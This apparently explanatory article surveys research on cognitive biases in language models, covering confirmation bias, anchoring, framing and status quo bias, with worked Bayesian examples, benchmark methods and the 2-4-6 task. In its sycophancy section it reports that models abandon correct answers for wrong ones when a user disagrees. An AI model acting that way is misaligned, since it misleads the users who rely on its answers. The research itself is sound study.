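# Confirmation Bias and Other Cognitive Biases in Language Models Trained on Skewed Data

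## What cognitive bias, slant and confirmation bias mean in a language model

A language model, the kind of program behind chatbots such as ChatGPT and Claude, produces text by predicting what is likely to come next from the words so far. These models show some of the cognitive biases, or systematic errors of judgment, that psychologists have documented in people. One suspected cause is the text they learn from, which may heavily favour one side of a question. A model trained on such text might pick up the favoured answer. It might also accept evidence that supports that answer more readily than evidence that contradicts it. Only this unequal treatment of evidence is confirmation bias in the strict sense, and a test that detects the favoured answer can miss it.

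### How a model learns, and why frequency matters

A language model takes a sequence of tokens, which are words or pieces of words, and computes a probability for every token that might come next. *Talking About Large Language Models* (Shanahan, 2022) gives the example of the prompt "The first person to walk on the Moon was". A user reads this as a question about history, but the model computes which words are most likely to follow the phrase, given the statistics of a vast body of English text, and produces "Neil Armstrong". When asked where Frodo Baggins went after the ring was destroyed, it produces "the Shire" by the same computation, even though that answer is a detail from a novel rather than a fact.

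A model acquires these probabilities mostly in pretraining, the first and largest stage of training. The model predicts each next token in a huge corpus, and the training program adjusts its weights (the numbers, often billions of them, that determine its output) to raise the probability of the token that actually came next. The penalty for each prediction is the negative logarithm of the probability the model gave that token. Suppose a phrase occurs a hundred times in the corpus, followed ninety times by "safe" and ten times by "harmful". If the model gives "safe" a probability of p and "harmful" a probability of 1 − p, its average penalty is −0.9 log p − 0.1 log(1 − p), which is smallest at p = 0.9. Pretraining thus pushes a model to reproduce the proportions in its text, whether or not the majority is right.

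Few sentences in real corpora recur word for word, so the model has to generalise across wordings. It also learns which kinds of document make which claims, so it may answer a prompt in the style of a health-scare article differently from one in the style of a textbook. The proportion of training text that supports a claim therefore influences the model's answer but does not determine it.

Pretraining produces a base model, which continues text but does not reliably follow requests. Engineers may then train it to predict more documents (continued pretraining) or train it on a smaller set of examples (fine-tuning). Instruction tuning is fine-tuning that teaches a model to follow requests. Developers usually add training on human preferences, in which people compare answers and the model learns to produce the kind they prefer. A model's stored knowledge is what it can then answer from its weights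 alone, with no documents in the prompt. Chance affects every stage, for instance through the order of the examples. Researchers control these random choices with a number called the seed, and repeat a training run with several seeds to see how much of a result is due to chance.

Skewed data are training text in which one claim, side or type of example appears more often than in some stated reference. Without a reference, "balanced" has no meaning. If 95% of the documents on the shape of the Earth in a corpus call it round, the corpus is skewed relative to an even split but barely skewed relative to what geographers think. Experimenters avoid this problem by setting the skew level themselves, which is the share of documents on a question that support one side.

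### Cognitive bias needs a standard

A cognitive bias is a systematic departure from a stated standard of good judgment, such as logic, probability or consistency. Random mistakes do not count, since they fall in every direction. Three well-known examples depart from different standards:

- *Anchoring*: a model estimates a bridge's length as greater after reading an irrelevant large number than after reading an irrelevant small one.
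- *Framing*: a model recommends an operation that 90% of patients survive and advises against the same operation when the prompt gives the death rate as 10%.
- *Belief bias*: a model accepts "all roses are flowers; some flowers fade quickly; so some roses fade quickly" because the conclusion is believable, although it does not follow.

Researchers usually measure such effects by comparing answers to two nearly identical prompts, and can express the difference as a bias score. Whether a difference is an error depends on the standard, which can be disputed. In *Beliefs and Behavior in Language Models*, Smolin and Wilder (2026) gave models the same decision in several forms, with payoffs that should lead to the same choice. Weaker models often required more confidence before acting when the prompt described the action as a bet. Smolin and Wilder decline to call this apparent framing error irrational,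 because risk aversion could justify more caution about a bet.

### The three parts of confirmation bias

*Confirmation Bias* (Nickerson, 1998), a review of the psychological literature, is the usual reference for confirmation bias in people. It covers any handling of evidence that is "partial to existing beliefs, expectations, or a hypothesis in hand", and the experiments it describes can be roughly grouped by whether they test how people seek, interpret or weight evidence.

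*Seeking* is the choice of what to look at. Suppose someone is trying to discover the concept "small circle" and guesses "small red circle". If they check only small red circles, every check succeeds, and they never see a small yellow circle, which would refute the guess. People showed the same habit in Wason's rule-discovery task, a puzzle about triplets of numbers.

*Interpreting* evidence means deciding what it shows. Nickerson describes an experiment by Darley and Gross in which two groups watched the same videotape of a child taking an academic test. The group that believed she came from a well-off background rated her performance above grade level, while the group that believed she came from a poor one rated it below.

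*Weighting* is how much the evidence changes the conclusion once its meaning is clear. Peterson and DuCharme had people watch draws of coloured chips and judge which of two urns they came from. The first thirty draws favoured one urn and the next thirty favoured the other, so after all sixty the evidence was exactly even. People still tended to choose the urn that the early draws favoured.

Nickerson qualifies the definition of confirmation bias in two ways that matter for language models. People show the bias even when they have no stake in the answer, so the definition does not require a wish to be right. The definition also excludes deliberate advocacy, such as a lawyer presenting one side of a case. By the same reasoning, a one-sided essay that a model writes on request is not evidence of confirmation bias.

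### Slant and sycophancy are different things

Slant is a model's tendency to favor one answer to a question before it is shown any evidence. For example, a model has a slant if it answers "harmful" nine times in ten when asked about a food additive with nothing else in the prompt. The slant may be a fault inherited from skewed data or a fair summary of good evidence. In either case, knowing the slant is not enough to predict how the model will respond to the next study it reads.

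Sycophancy is agreement with the view a user states or implies, regardless of what the model would otherwise answer. It seems to come in good part from the later stages of training. *How RLHF Amplifies Sycophancy* (2026) observes that it often increases after training on human preferences, and attributes this partly to biases in the human judgments, which can lead the learned reward to favour agreement over correctness. *A Rational Analysis of the Effects of Sycophantic AI* (2026) cites a test on medical and mathematical questions in which, in 14.7% of cases, models abandoned a correct answer for a wrong one after the user disagreed.

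Some researchers use "confirmation bias" for what is really sycophancy. Adas, Tsvilodub and colleagues (2026), in *Confirming Our Biases?*, gave six models prompts that state an opinion ("I personally believe that abortion is totally justified") and then ask a yes-or-no question about it. They counted how often the answer matched the opinion, and found that models adapted to the user's framing even on factual topics. They say the term refers "not to models holding beliefs" but to alignment with cues in the prompt. Kim and Torr (2025), in *Single LLM Debate, MoLaCE*, study "input confirmation bias". One of their prompts asks which health risks science has proven MSG to cause, and a model will tend to list alleged harms and neglect the consensus that MSG is safe. Both effects may well strengthen confirmation bias in the *user*, but the prompt supplies the view that the answers favour, so neither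 design shows whether the model is biased towards views it already had.

When a user contradicts a model's initial view, sycophancy makes the model too quick to change that view, while confirmation bias makes it too slow. The two errors could cancel out, leaving a model that looks reasonable. When the user agrees with the model, both errors reinforce its view, and an experimenter cannot tell them apart. A test of confirmation bias alone therefore presents evidence without any sign of what the user thinks.

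Giving way to a user is not always a mistake, since a user's statement can be evidence. *Is Sycophancy a Form of In-Context Updating?* (2026) reports that models often shift towards a claim whoever makes it, and that when a seemingly reliable source contradicts the user, they more often side with the source. On this view, deference to users is one case of a broader tendency to adopt whatever the context asserts, and training it away risks making models less responsive to context in general. *BASIL* (2025) tries to separate sycophancy from justified updating by measuring how far an answer shifts towards the user beyond what the evidence rationally justifies. This requires a standard for how far evidence should move an answer, usually Bayes' rule.

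### A worked example with Bayes' rule

Bayes' rule is simplest in odds. A probability of 0.90 is odds of 9:1, nine chances for the claim to every one against. The strength of a piece of evidence is its likelihood ratio: how probable the evidence is if the claim is true, divided by how probable it is if the claim is false. The rule is then a multiplication:

new odds = old odds × likelihood ratio

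Suppose a model gives a claim odds of 9:1 of being true and then reads counter-evidence, meaning text in the prompt that contradicts its stored knowledge or current guess. If the evidence is four times as likely when the claim is false, its likelihood ratio is 1:4, and the odds should fall to 9:4, a probability of 0.69. The model should still favour the claim, but less strongly.

To describe a model that departs from the rule, take logarithms, which turn the multiplication into a sum, and attach a weight *w* to the evidence:

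log new odds = log old odds + *w* × log likelihood ratio

A fair reasoner gives all evidence full weight (*w* = 1), while one with confirmation bias gives counter-evidence less weight than supporting evidence. Suppose a reasoner's slant, its strong starting view, is 9:1. If it gives counter-evidence of 1:4 half weight, that ratio becomes its square root, 1:2, and the odds fall only to 4.5:1, a probability of 0.82. If it gives equally strong supporting evidence (4:1) full weight, the odds rise from 9:1 to 36:1, a probability of 0.97.

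| How the model weighs evidence | After counter-evidence | After supporting evidence | After both |
|---|---|---|---|
| Full weight to both (Bayes' rule) | 9:4 (0.69) | 36:1 (0.97) | 9:1 (0.90) |
| Half weight to counter-evidence only (confirmation bias) | 4.5:1 (0.82) | 36:1 (0.97) | 18:1 (0.95) |
| Half weight to both (equal underweighting) | 4.5:1 (0.82) | 18:1 (0.95) | 9:1 (0.90) |

The last column shows why the bias is harmful. Two equally strong pieces of evidence on opposite sides should cancel out, but the model with confirmation bias ends up more confident than it started. Nickerson cites a similar finding that two people with opposing views can study the same evidence and both become more convinced of their own view.

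Underweighting all evidence equally is a different error, which psychologists call conservatism. It slows learning without favouring either side. Counter-evidence alone cannot distinguish it from confirmation bias, because both leave the model at 0.82. *Are LLM Belief Updates Consistent with Bayes' Theorem?* (2025) found that every model tested moved less than Bayes' theorem requires, so a weak response to contrary evidence is roughly what we should expect even from a model with no confirmation bias. A test for confirmation bias therefore has to include supporting evidence of equal strength.

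Confirmation bias also has to be measured in log odds, because percentage points can hide it. The fair reasoner's confidence falls by 21 percentage points on counter-evidence and rises by only 7 on supporting evidence, even though it weighs both equally. The confidence of the model with confirmation bias falls by 8 points and rises by 7, which looks even-handed even though the model gives counter-evidence less weight.

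A strong slant can also look like stubbornness. From 999:1, the same counter-evidence should take a model only to 999:4, still above 0.99, so a model that repeats its old answer after reading a contrary document may have updated correctly. The starting probability also does not always determine how far new evidence should move it. One head in two tosses of a coin and twenty heads in forty both suggest a 0.5 chance of heads, but the next toss should shift the first estimate much more. Li, Wu and colleagues (2026), in *Same Answer, Different Future*, call the current prediction a belief's content and the number of new observations it is worth its weight (a property of the old view, unlike *w* above). They described coin tosses to nine models, added new tosses and measured how far the estimates moved. Sixty-four old tosses, which should have counted as 64, counted as anything from 20 to 53 when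 the prompt listed the outcomes and from 9 to 151 when it gave only the totals. An experimenter therefore cannot tell from a model's answer alone how much new evidence will change it.

### Can a model have a bias without having beliefs?

One objection to saying that a model "holds" a claim is that confirmation bias protects beliefs, so the term does not apply if a language model has none. Shanahan argues that models lack beliefs because a model can register that "Burundi" is the likely next word in a sentence about Rwanda's southern neighbour without knowing where Burundi is. The model itself cannot check a sentence against the world, and a simple chatbot built on it cannot use "true" and "false" in all the ways people do. Two years later, in *Still "Talking About Large Language Models"*, Shanahan (2024) explained that this was a point about the proper use of words, not a metaphysical claim.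 On this account, "belief" becomes more apt as engineers add images, tools and bodies to the bare model.

The definitions still hold despite the objection because they can be stated in terms of behaviour alone. Slant is the distribution of a model's answers when the prompt contains no evidence. Weighting is how those answers change when the prompt includes matched evidence, and seeking is the pattern of tests the model proposes. "The model holds the claim at 0.90" then means that the model gives the claim a probability of 0.90 when asked.

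The behavioural version does need some consistency. If the number a model gives changes with every rewording of the question, the model has no single starting view to protect. Smolin and Wilder tested for this consistency with sixteen prompts about each case, using cases from kidney disease screening, the party game Werewolf and the results of social science experiments. They inferred one number, the model's supposed degree of belief, from some of its answers and used it to predict the others. For highly capable models, the predictions scored between 0.8 and 0.95 on a scale where 0.5 is chance and 1 is perfect. Predictions for weaker models scored much lower. Smolin and Wilder concede that a sceptic could accept every result and still deny that the models believe anything.

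Consistency is the more pressing worry in experiments on small models. Li and colleagues found that when Llama-3.1-8B, a model with eight billion parameters, was given a list of 64 tosses, its predictions of the next outcome followed the list fairly closely, but its stated estimates hardly did. Before attributing a starting view to such a model, an experimenter should ask for it in several ways and check that the answers agree.

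## Measuring cognitive biases with paired prompts

To detect a cognitive bias, researchers usually ask a model the same question twice and change one element that should not affect the answer. The control prompt is neutral, and the treatment prompt contains the element they expect to cause the bias. The method works even for questions that have no right answer, such as what share of a budget a manager should spend on advertising, because the model's answer still should not depend on an irrelevant number in the question.

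### The procedure

1. Choose a bias and state the standard of good judgment that it violates. For anchoring, the standard is that an irrelevant number should leave an estimate unchanged.
2. Write a control and a treatment prompt that differ only in the element under test, and give both the same answer options.
3. Put each prompt to the model several times, always in a fresh conversation so that one answer cannot influence the next.
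4. Take the difference between the average answers and scale it to lie between −1 and 1, with positive values for the direction in which people err. The result is the bias score.
5. Repeat with many scenarios, and test whether the average score differs from zero by more than chance would explain.

An anchoring item from Malberg, Poletukhin and colleagues (2024), in *A Comprehensive Evaluation of Cognitive Biases in LLMs*, shows how this works (LLM is short for large language model). The model plays a marketing manager at a telecommunications company who has to allocate a budget for promoting a new service on social media. The control prompt asks which allocation level the manager chooses, with eleven options from 0% to 100%. The treatment prompt first asks whether the manager intends to allocate more than 87%. Suppose a model gives these answers, which are invented:

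| Prompt | Ten invented answers (%) | Mean |
|---|---|---|
| Control | 30, 40, 40, 40, 50, 30, 40, 50, 40, 40 | 40 |
| Treatment | 60, 50, 60, 70, 60, 50, 60, 70, 60, 60 | 60 |

Kraishan (2026), in *The Long Road to the Same Answer*, divides the shift by the full width of the scale:

bias score = *k* × (treatment mean − control mean) / width of scale

The direction parameter *k* is +1 if the human bias would raise the answer and −1 if the bias would lower it. An anchor of 87% should pull an estimate of 40% upwards, so *k* is +1 and the score is 20/100 = 0.20.

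Malberg and colleagues usually divide by the larger of the two answers instead, which here gives 20/60 = 0.33. With that formula, a 20-point shift scores 0.67 if it goes from 10% to 30% but 0.20 if it goes from 80% to 100%. Scores from studies that use different formulas are therefore not comparable, even when both scales run from −1 to 1.

The repetition in step 3 matters because models choose their words partly at random. A setting called temperature controls the amount of randomness. At 0 a model takes the likeliest next token, and at 1 it samples from its own probabilities. Wadi and Fredette (2025) object that evaluations using a single answer per prompt ignore this variation. Malberg and colleagues took one answer at temperature 0 and relied on many scenarios, while Kraishan took ten answers at temperature 1.

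With open models, an experimenter can read the probabilities directly instead of sampling answers. Valencia-Clavijo (2025), in *Anchors in the Machine*, showed six small models either a low or a high anchor, computed the probability of every answer from 0% to 100%, and compared the averages for the two anchors. This method detects shifts too small to change the most likely answer.

Some responses will not fit the options. The smallest model that Malberg and colleagues tested failed to choose an option in 33% of cases. One of Kraishan's models gave a raw quantity, such as a percentage, instead of an option number in 7.2% of its responses. Reporting these failures separately for control and treatment is useful because a treatment that causes more of them also changes which answers are left to compare.

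Step 5 is easy to get wrong. Ten thousand answers to the budget question give a precise measure of how a model handles that question, but very little evidence about anchoring in general. The experimenter should first average the answers to each item, then treat those averages as the observations. Suppose five items score 0.20, 0.10, 0.25, 0.05 and 0.15. Their mean is 0.15 and their standard deviation is 0.079, so the *t* statistic, the mean divided by its standard error, is 0.15 / (0.079/√5) = 4.2. If the true average were zero, a test with five items would give a *t* value at least this far from zero about 1.3% of the time (p = 0.013). An experimenter who tests several biases at once also needs to correct for the number of tests, because one of them may well look significant by chance.

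### A benchmark of 30,000 tests

Malberg and colleagues built the largest of the test sets discussed here. They selected 30 cognitive biases from a chart of 188, mostly by how often the management literature mentions them. They combined 25 industry groups with eight manager positions each to get 200 scenarios, and generated five variations of the test for each bias in every scenario, for a total of 30,000 cases.

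People wrote the templates, and GPT-4o, an OpenAI model, filled in the details. Any detail that appears in both prompts of a pair got the same text, to keep the prompts consistent. A hand check of 300 cases found three with flaws that could affect the test. The benchmark relies on its creators' judgment that the 30 designs measure the right thing. In the published version, Malberg and colleagues (2025) describe revising each design until they all agreed that it was valid.

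Some pairs have no neutral control. In the test for status quo bias, a disproportionate preference for the current state of affairs, both prompts offer the same two options, but each prompt labels a different one as the status quo. A model that favors option A regardless of the label will choose it both times and score zero. Only a model whose choice follows the label gets a high score.

In 2024, the 20 models in the study averaged 0.39 on anchoring and 0.41 on framing, and they also showed most of the other biases in the same direction as humans. The clearest exceptions were status quo bias and the disposition effect, the tendency to sell investments that have gained value and keep those that have lost it. Developers have long since replaced these models, so the scores are of historical interest, but the test items remain in use.

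### Newer models and longer reasoning

Many current models reason in writing before they answer. In a common account of human bias, anchoring and framing come from fast, intuitive judgment that slower thinking can correct. If the same holds for models, more reasoning should reduce bias. Kraishan tested this with 30 items from the benchmark, five for each of six biases. Seven models from four families (Claude, GPT, DeepSeek and Qwen) answered them in 12,350 calls.

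| Bias | Pattern in people | Mean score | Corrected p |
|---|---|---|---|
| Anchoring | Estimates move towards an irrelevant number | +0.163 | 0.037 |
| Framing | The same figure looks better in positive terms | −0.336 | 0.010 |
| Loss aversion | Losses count for more than equal gains | −0.586 | 0.256 |
| Confirmation bias | Objections count for less after a decision | −0.139 | 0.227 |
| Escalation of commitment | People stick to a failing plan they chose themselves | −0.070 | 0.197 |
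| Availability | A recent example makes an event seem likelier | −0.035 | 0.256 |

Anchoring ran in the human direction in all seven models. Framing, loss aversion, confirmation bias and escalation ran against it in all seven, while availability was small and changed sign in one model. Only the results for anchoring and framing are statistically reliable across items. Loss aversion has by far the largest average, but its five items disagree so much that the confidence interval stretches from −0.914 to +0.031. (The confirmation item covers only a small part of that bias, which needs tests of its own.)

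Kraishan compared reasoning models with their non-reasoning counterparts using the size of each bias score and ignoring its sign. The reasoning models scored 0.031 higher, with a confidence interval from −0.010 to +0.074, so there is no good evidence of a difference either way. Bias also did not reliably fall as a model reasoned for longer. In the Claude model, which gave the cleanest test, each doubling of the reasoning tokens was associated with a change of about +0.003, which is indistinguishable from zero.

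The range of reasoning lengths was narrow, however. Kraishan requested ceilings of up to 8,192 tokens, but the Claude model used only 620 on average at the highest ceiling, and GPT-5.1 used about 117 at every setting above zero. The DeepSeek and Qwen reasoning models often exceeded the lowest ceiling. No model averaged more than about 3,400 tokens on any item, so the experiment provides little evidence about the much longer reasoning that models can now do. It does give a good reason to record both the tokens a model was allowed and the tokens it used.

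An instruction to restate every number in the prompt before answering lowered anchoring on all five items. The average reduction was only 0.015, and with so few items it was not quite statistically significant (p = 0.057).

### Why the sign of the score matters

Studies commonly report how often a model shows the human bias and call the rest "resistance", which can hide a bias in the opposite direction. Suppose one model gives the same evaluation however a figure is framed, and another consistently prefers the negative wording. Both would count as resistant, but the second model's answers still depend on the framing, which is no better for someone relying on its advice than a human-like bias would be. A signed score separates the two models, at 0 and, say, −0.34.

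The absolute value of the score is also useful, since positive and negative scores on different items can cancel out in an average. But random variation makes it larger. Malberg and colleagues included a baseline that picked options at random. Its signed scores averaged almost exactly zero, as they should, but its absolute scores averaged 0.54, compared with 0.36 for the real models. An erratic model can therefore look more biased than a consistently biased one, so a study should report both measures.

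Kraishan's reversals also need checking because a sign error could have produced them. The benchmark's formula subtracts the treatment answer from the control answer and multiplies the result by *k*. Kraishan's formula subtracts the control answer from the treatment answer but uses the benchmark's *k*, applied "as specified". If the stored values of *k* suit the benchmark's order of subtraction, Kraishan's order gives every human-like shift a negative score. Anchoring might be an exception, because the benchmark's full formula can measure distance from a reference point such as the anchor, and Kraishan's does not.

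Kraishan states that positive scores always mean the human direction, and suggests that newer models may have overcorrected as a result of training on human preferences. That may be right, but the 2024 models scored positive on framing with items from the same pool, so either models have changed direction since then or the sign convention has changed. Rescoring a few of the released answers by hand would show which. The finding that longer reasoning did not shrink the bias does not depend on the sign, because it uses only the size of the scores.

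### Status quo bias in policy advice

Paired prompts can also test the kind of advice people ask for. The University of Waterloo's *AI chatbots hesitant to recommend change* (2026) describes how Seth Wynes, Aarya Shah and Victoria Milardović asked 11 models about climate-related choices, using nearly 55,000 prompts. The models recommended going ahead with a plan 70% of the time if it was already in place and 34% if it was new.

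In an example from ScholarPeer's *Chatbots Lean Toward the Status Quo* (2026), a political staffer asks a chatbot whether to pause wind turbines while birds migrate, which would forfeit 1% of the emissions they save. The chatbot advises against it. When the pause is already policy and the staffer asks about repealing it, the same chatbot recommends keeping it. The researchers wrote 24 such scenarios, varied the trade-off in each from 1% to 100% in steps of one percentage point, and presented every version both as a new plan and as an existing one. Each model therefore received 4,800 prompts, for a total of 28,800 across the six models in this part of the study. Differences between models accounted for only 6.2% of the variation in the answers.

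ScholarPeer also reports that the odds of a recommendation to go ahead were 7.5 times higher for existing plans. The overall percentages, 70% versus 34%, differ by a factor of about two but give an odds ratio of about 4.5, because odds exaggerate differences between percentages in this range. The higher reported figure probably comes from a statistical model that compares answers within the same scenario and chatbot.

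The researchers found no strong sign of the bias in recipes, where 40% of the suggestions were vegetarian or vegan, or in home heating, where 21% were heat pumps. For cars, the models were 4.1 times more likely to suggest an electric vehicle to a user whose old car was electric, a result the researchers call tentative.

These findings conflict with the 2024 benchmark, in which models on average preferred change. The models, topics and questions all differ, so there is no way to tell which of them explains the conflict. A score for "status quo bias" on one set of scenarios is therefore weak evidence of how a model will behave on another.

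### Familiar questions, answer order and wording

In the classic anchoring experiment, Tversky and Kahneman asked people what percentage of African countries belonged to the United Nations. Those who first saw the number 65 gave higher estimates than those who saw 10. Many textbooks and articles describe this result, so a model may have learned it from its training text. It could then reproduce the human error from those descriptions, or avoid it because it was trained on warnings about it. Either way, its answer would not show how it treats an unfamiliar number.

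Valencia-Clavijo kept this question as a check on the method but left it out of the totals. The other questions were about different groups of countries, such as Asian or French-speaking ones, and some used new pairs of anchors, from 15 and 70 to 35 and 90, always 55 points apart. A published benchmark can end up in training text in the same way. Malberg and colleagues ask developers not to train on theirs, but developers may not comply, so an experimenter who reuses the items with a newer model should add some new ones.

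Models also favour certain answers whatever the question. *RBCorr* (Bhatt and Ivanova, 2026) measured this response bias in 12 open models, using sets of questions in which each answer was correct equally often. The models leaned moderately towards "no" on yes-or-no questions and strongly towards option 1 on questions with three numbered options. In one extreme case, the base version of Llama-3.1-8B gave the same answer to about 91% of the yes-or-no questions in a reading comprehension test, and got 59% right.

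Bhatt and Ivanova then corrected for the model's preference for one answer. They took 100 questions with a balanced mix of correct answers, computed the average log probability that the model gave to "yes" and to "no", and subtracted these averages from its scores on the remaining questions. Accuracy on the reading test rose by 29 percentage points, so most of the model's errors came from this preference. The correction has to be recalculated for each model and prompt format, because it kept most of its benefit in only about 10% of cases when they applied it to a different one.

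A constant lean toward one option position affects the control and treatment prompts alike, so much of it cancels out when their answers are compared. It can still distort the result when it is so strong that the answer can hardly change, or when the options swap meanings between the two prompts. To correct for this, researchers can run each pair with the options in both orders and average the results. Malberg and colleagues reversed the order in a random half of their tests, which protects the overall averages but not individual item scores.

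The wording of a question can produce a false bias in a similar way. 404 Media reported on a study of moral advice in which people and models judged whether someone was wrong to do something, or wrong not to do it. People's answers shifted by 4.6 percentage points between "yes" and "no" wordings, while the four models' answers shifted by 9.8 to 33.7 points. According to PsyPost, the models' answers also favoured inaction more than people's did. To separate the two effects, an experimenter has to ask both "Should I do this?" and "Should I refrain from doing this?" A model biased towards inaction will answer "no" to the first and "yes" to the second, while a model biased towards the word "no" will answer "no" to both.

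The same problem could affect the turbine example, where answering "no" preserves the current policy whether the question is about introducing the pause or repealing it. A general tendency to answer "no" would then look like status quo bias. The researchers phrased each dilemma in two ways, but this rules out such a tendency as the explanation only if "yes" preserves the current policy in one of the phrasings.

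Rewording a prompt can shift the answer slightly even when the meaning stays the same. In the budget item, the treatment adds an extra question as well as a number, so some of the shift may not come from the number. One solution is to compare a high anchor with a low one in otherwise identical prompts, as Valencia-Clavijo did. Another is to add a second control that rewords the first without changing its meaning. The difference between the two controls shows how large a shift wording alone can cause.

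### Treatments that carry real information

Comparing the difference between responses to paired prompts with zero is a fair test of bias only if the added element is irrelevant. Several of the benchmark's treatments fail this condition. In its availability test, the control prompt asks how likely an outcome is, and the treatment adds a recent example of that outcome. The example is weak evidence, so a sensible forecaster might raise the estimate slightly. In the test of risk compensation, the treatment adds a new regulation that makes a risky option safer. The benchmark counts a greater willingness to take the risk as bias, although a lower risk is a good reason to be more willing.

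In the test for the planning fallacy, the habit of underestimating how long projects take, the treatment prompt reports how far similar projects overran. A model *should* change its answer here, so giving the same answer to both prompts is a mistake. For items like this, the change in the model's answer should be compared with the change that Bayes' rule would justify.

Sometimes the standard itself contains an error. The benchmark's loss aversion test offers a choice between a sure gain of *a* and a gamble with equal chances of winning λ*a* and losing *a*. Malberg and colleagues require λ to be greater than 2 and describe the gamble as more profitable on average. But its expected value is (λ − 1)*a*/2, which exceeds the sure gain only when λ is greater than 3. With λ = 2.5, the gamble is worth only 0.75*a*, so the test would score a model as loss-averse for choosing the option with the higher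 expected value. If λ is above 3 in some items and below 3 in others, that might also help explain why Kraishan's five loss aversion items gave such different results.

Real information may account for part of the Waterloo result too. A policy already in force has usually survived some debate, people have made plans around it, and repealing it would be disruptive. Someone who already drives an electric car probably has a charger at home. Some preference for the status quo is reasonable in both cases, so the gap of 36 percentage points between existing and new policies is better read as an upper limit on the bias. Researchers could sharpen the test by stating in both prompts that switching takes no money or effort and that nobody has yet studied the policy's merits, then measuring how much of the gap remains.

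## Testing whether a model seeks and accepts evidence against its own view

Paired prompts work well for testing biases in which an irrelevant detail changes the answer. Confirmation bias involves relevant evidence, which should change the answer, so testing for it takes more steps: the model has to commit to a view and then either look for evidence or receive some. Researchers have built a benchmark of each kind, and the one in which the model looks for evidence is based on a puzzle from 1960.

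### The 2-4-6 task

Wason (1960), in *On the failure to eliminate hypotheses in a conceptual task*, told 29 psychology students that the numbers 2, 4, 6 conformed to a simple rule. The rule was "three numbers in increasing order of magnitude", and the students tried to discover it by writing down other sets of three numbers, with a reason for each. Wason told them whether each set conformed. They were to announce the rule only when they felt highly confident.

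The puzzle is hard because the obvious guesses are special cases of the rule. A student who guesses "numbers increasing by two" and tries 8, 10, 12 and then 20, 22, 24 gets a yes each time, and could keep trying such sequences forever without learning that the guess is too narrow. Trying 1, 2, 3 would refute it. Six students were correct the first time they announced a rule, 22 were wrong the first time, and one never announced a rule.

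To measure how the students tested their ideas, Wason compared each written reason with the triple it accompanied and with every later triple. The I:C ratio is the number of triples incompatible with the reasons divided by the number compatible with them, so a lower ratio means more confirmation bias. It averaged 1.79 for the six students whose first announced rule was right and 0.24 for the 22 whose first rule was wrong. The six successful students also tried more triples before announcing a rule, an average of 8.0 compared with 3.7. After Wason told students that their rule was wrong, the next triple they tried still fitted that rule in 16 of 31 cases.

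### When a confirming test is the right one

Klayman and Ha (1987), in *Confirmation, Disconfirmation, and Information in Hypothesis Testing*, argued that much of what psychologists call confirmation bias is better understood as a "positive test strategy", a tendency to test cases that one expects to have the property being studied. Such tests can also refute a guess, depending on how the guess relates to the truth.

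A short game from Jhaveri, GX-Chen and colleagues (2026), in *Failing to Falsify*, which adapts the 2-4-6 task for language models, shows how. The model learns that 12, −36, −36 fits a hidden rule, which is that all three numbers are even. It guesses that the second and third numbers must be equal. It tests 2, 4, 4, gets a yes and repeats its guess. It then tests 4, 6, 6, gets another yes and repeats its guess again. It could have chosen any of four kinds of test:

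| Test | Fits the guess? | Fits the hidden rule? | Result for the guess |
|---|---|---|---|
| 4, 6, 6 | Yes | Yes | Survives |
| 1, 3, 3 | Yes | No | Refuted |
| 2, 4, 6 | No | Yes | Refuted |
| 1, 2, 3 | No | No | Survives |

The compatible test 1, 3, 3 would have refuted the guess just as surely as the incompatible test 2, 4, 6. The model's mistake was to keep choosing even numbers. In Wason's puzzle, compatible tests rarely help because every triple that fits a typical guess also fits the rule. But if the guess is broader than the rule, every triple that fits the rule also fits the guess, and only a compatible test can refute it.

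Jhaveri and colleagues acknowledge the objection and reply that their hidden rules are generally broad, as Wason's was. This is true of many of the games, such as those with the rule "at least one number is odd", but each of the test's four sets of rules also includes a narrower one: all the numbers end in 1, all are odd, all are prime, or all are cubes. Only about one triple in a thousand in the game's range has all three numbers ending in 1.

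### A rule game for language models

The 2-4-6 task is probably in models' training data, so a fair test needs new rules. Jhaveri and colleagues used a language model to write sets of four rules, then replaced one rule in each set with a rule that people had proposed in earlier research. Each game starts with a triple that satisfies all four rules in a set, so the triple doesn't reveal which one is the hidden rule. For example, the numbers 97, 67, 37 are all prime, all positive and in non-increasing order, and they include at least one prime. Four sets, five starting triples for each set and four possible hidden rules for each triple make 80 games.

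A game lasts 45 rounds. In each round the model states its current guess at the hidden rule, proposes a triple and is told whether the triple fits the rule. Unlike Wason's students, it is never told whether a guess is right, and the game continues even after a correct one. A game counts as solved if any guess matches the rule.

One language model judged whether each guess matched. Another turned each guess into a short computer program that checked whether the next triple fitted the guess. One of the researchers reviewed 200 decisions of each kind and found that 99% of the first kind and 98.5% of the second were correct. To check whether a stated guess reflects a fairly stable view, the researchers took 100 guesses by one small model and had it guess again ten times from the same point. Of the new guesses, 82% agreed with the original.

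The ratio pools the tests from all the games:

I:C = incompatible tests in all games / compatible tests in all games

The count for each game stops at the first correct guess. If a model proposes 30 incompatible and 100 compatible triples, its ratio is 0.30. Wason instead compared a triple with several earlier reasons and averaged the ratios of individual students, so his 1.79 is not a target for models.

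The study reports on eleven models, but three of these are second runs of the same model with its thinking mode switched on, in which it writes out its reasoning before it answers. These are the results with the plain instructions:

| Model | Thinking | Games solved | Solved before any test | I:C |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-8B | Off | 6% | 1% | 0.35 |
| Qwen3-8B | On | 21% | 9% | 0.15 |
| Qwen3-14B | Off | 23% | 18% | 0.72 |
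| Qwen3-14B | On | 34% | 13% | 0.19 |
| Qwen3-32B | Off | 33% | 23% | 0.50 |
| Qwen3-32B | On | 41% | 15% | 0.14 |
| Llama-3.3-70B | Off | 21% | 5% | 0.37 |
| GPT-4o | Off | 11% | 11% | 0.25 |
| DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Llama-70B | On | 35% | 8% | 0.32 |
| QwQ-32B | On | 50% | 11% | 0.36 |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | On | 73% | 9% | 0.66 |

Every model proposed more compatible tests than incompatible ones. Success ranged from 6% to 73%, and reached 78% when the researchers added prompts meant to reduce the bias. Newer models have replaced most of the models tested, so the scores are a poor guide to how current models would perform.

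The fourth column matters because a model can solve a game by luck before it tests anything. GPT-4o solved nine games, all with its first guess, and solved none of the other 71 despite 45 rounds of testing. Qwen3-14B without thinking had the highest ratio in the table but solved only four games through testing.

### How much the ratio explains

Jhaveri and colleagues found that I:C ratio correlated positively with success rate, both among models with thinking and among those without. These correlations were statistically significant, but they include runs with the bias-reducing prompts. The rows in the table alone give rank correlations of 0.66 for the six with thinking and 0.80 for the five without. Both are positive, but neither is significant with so few rows.

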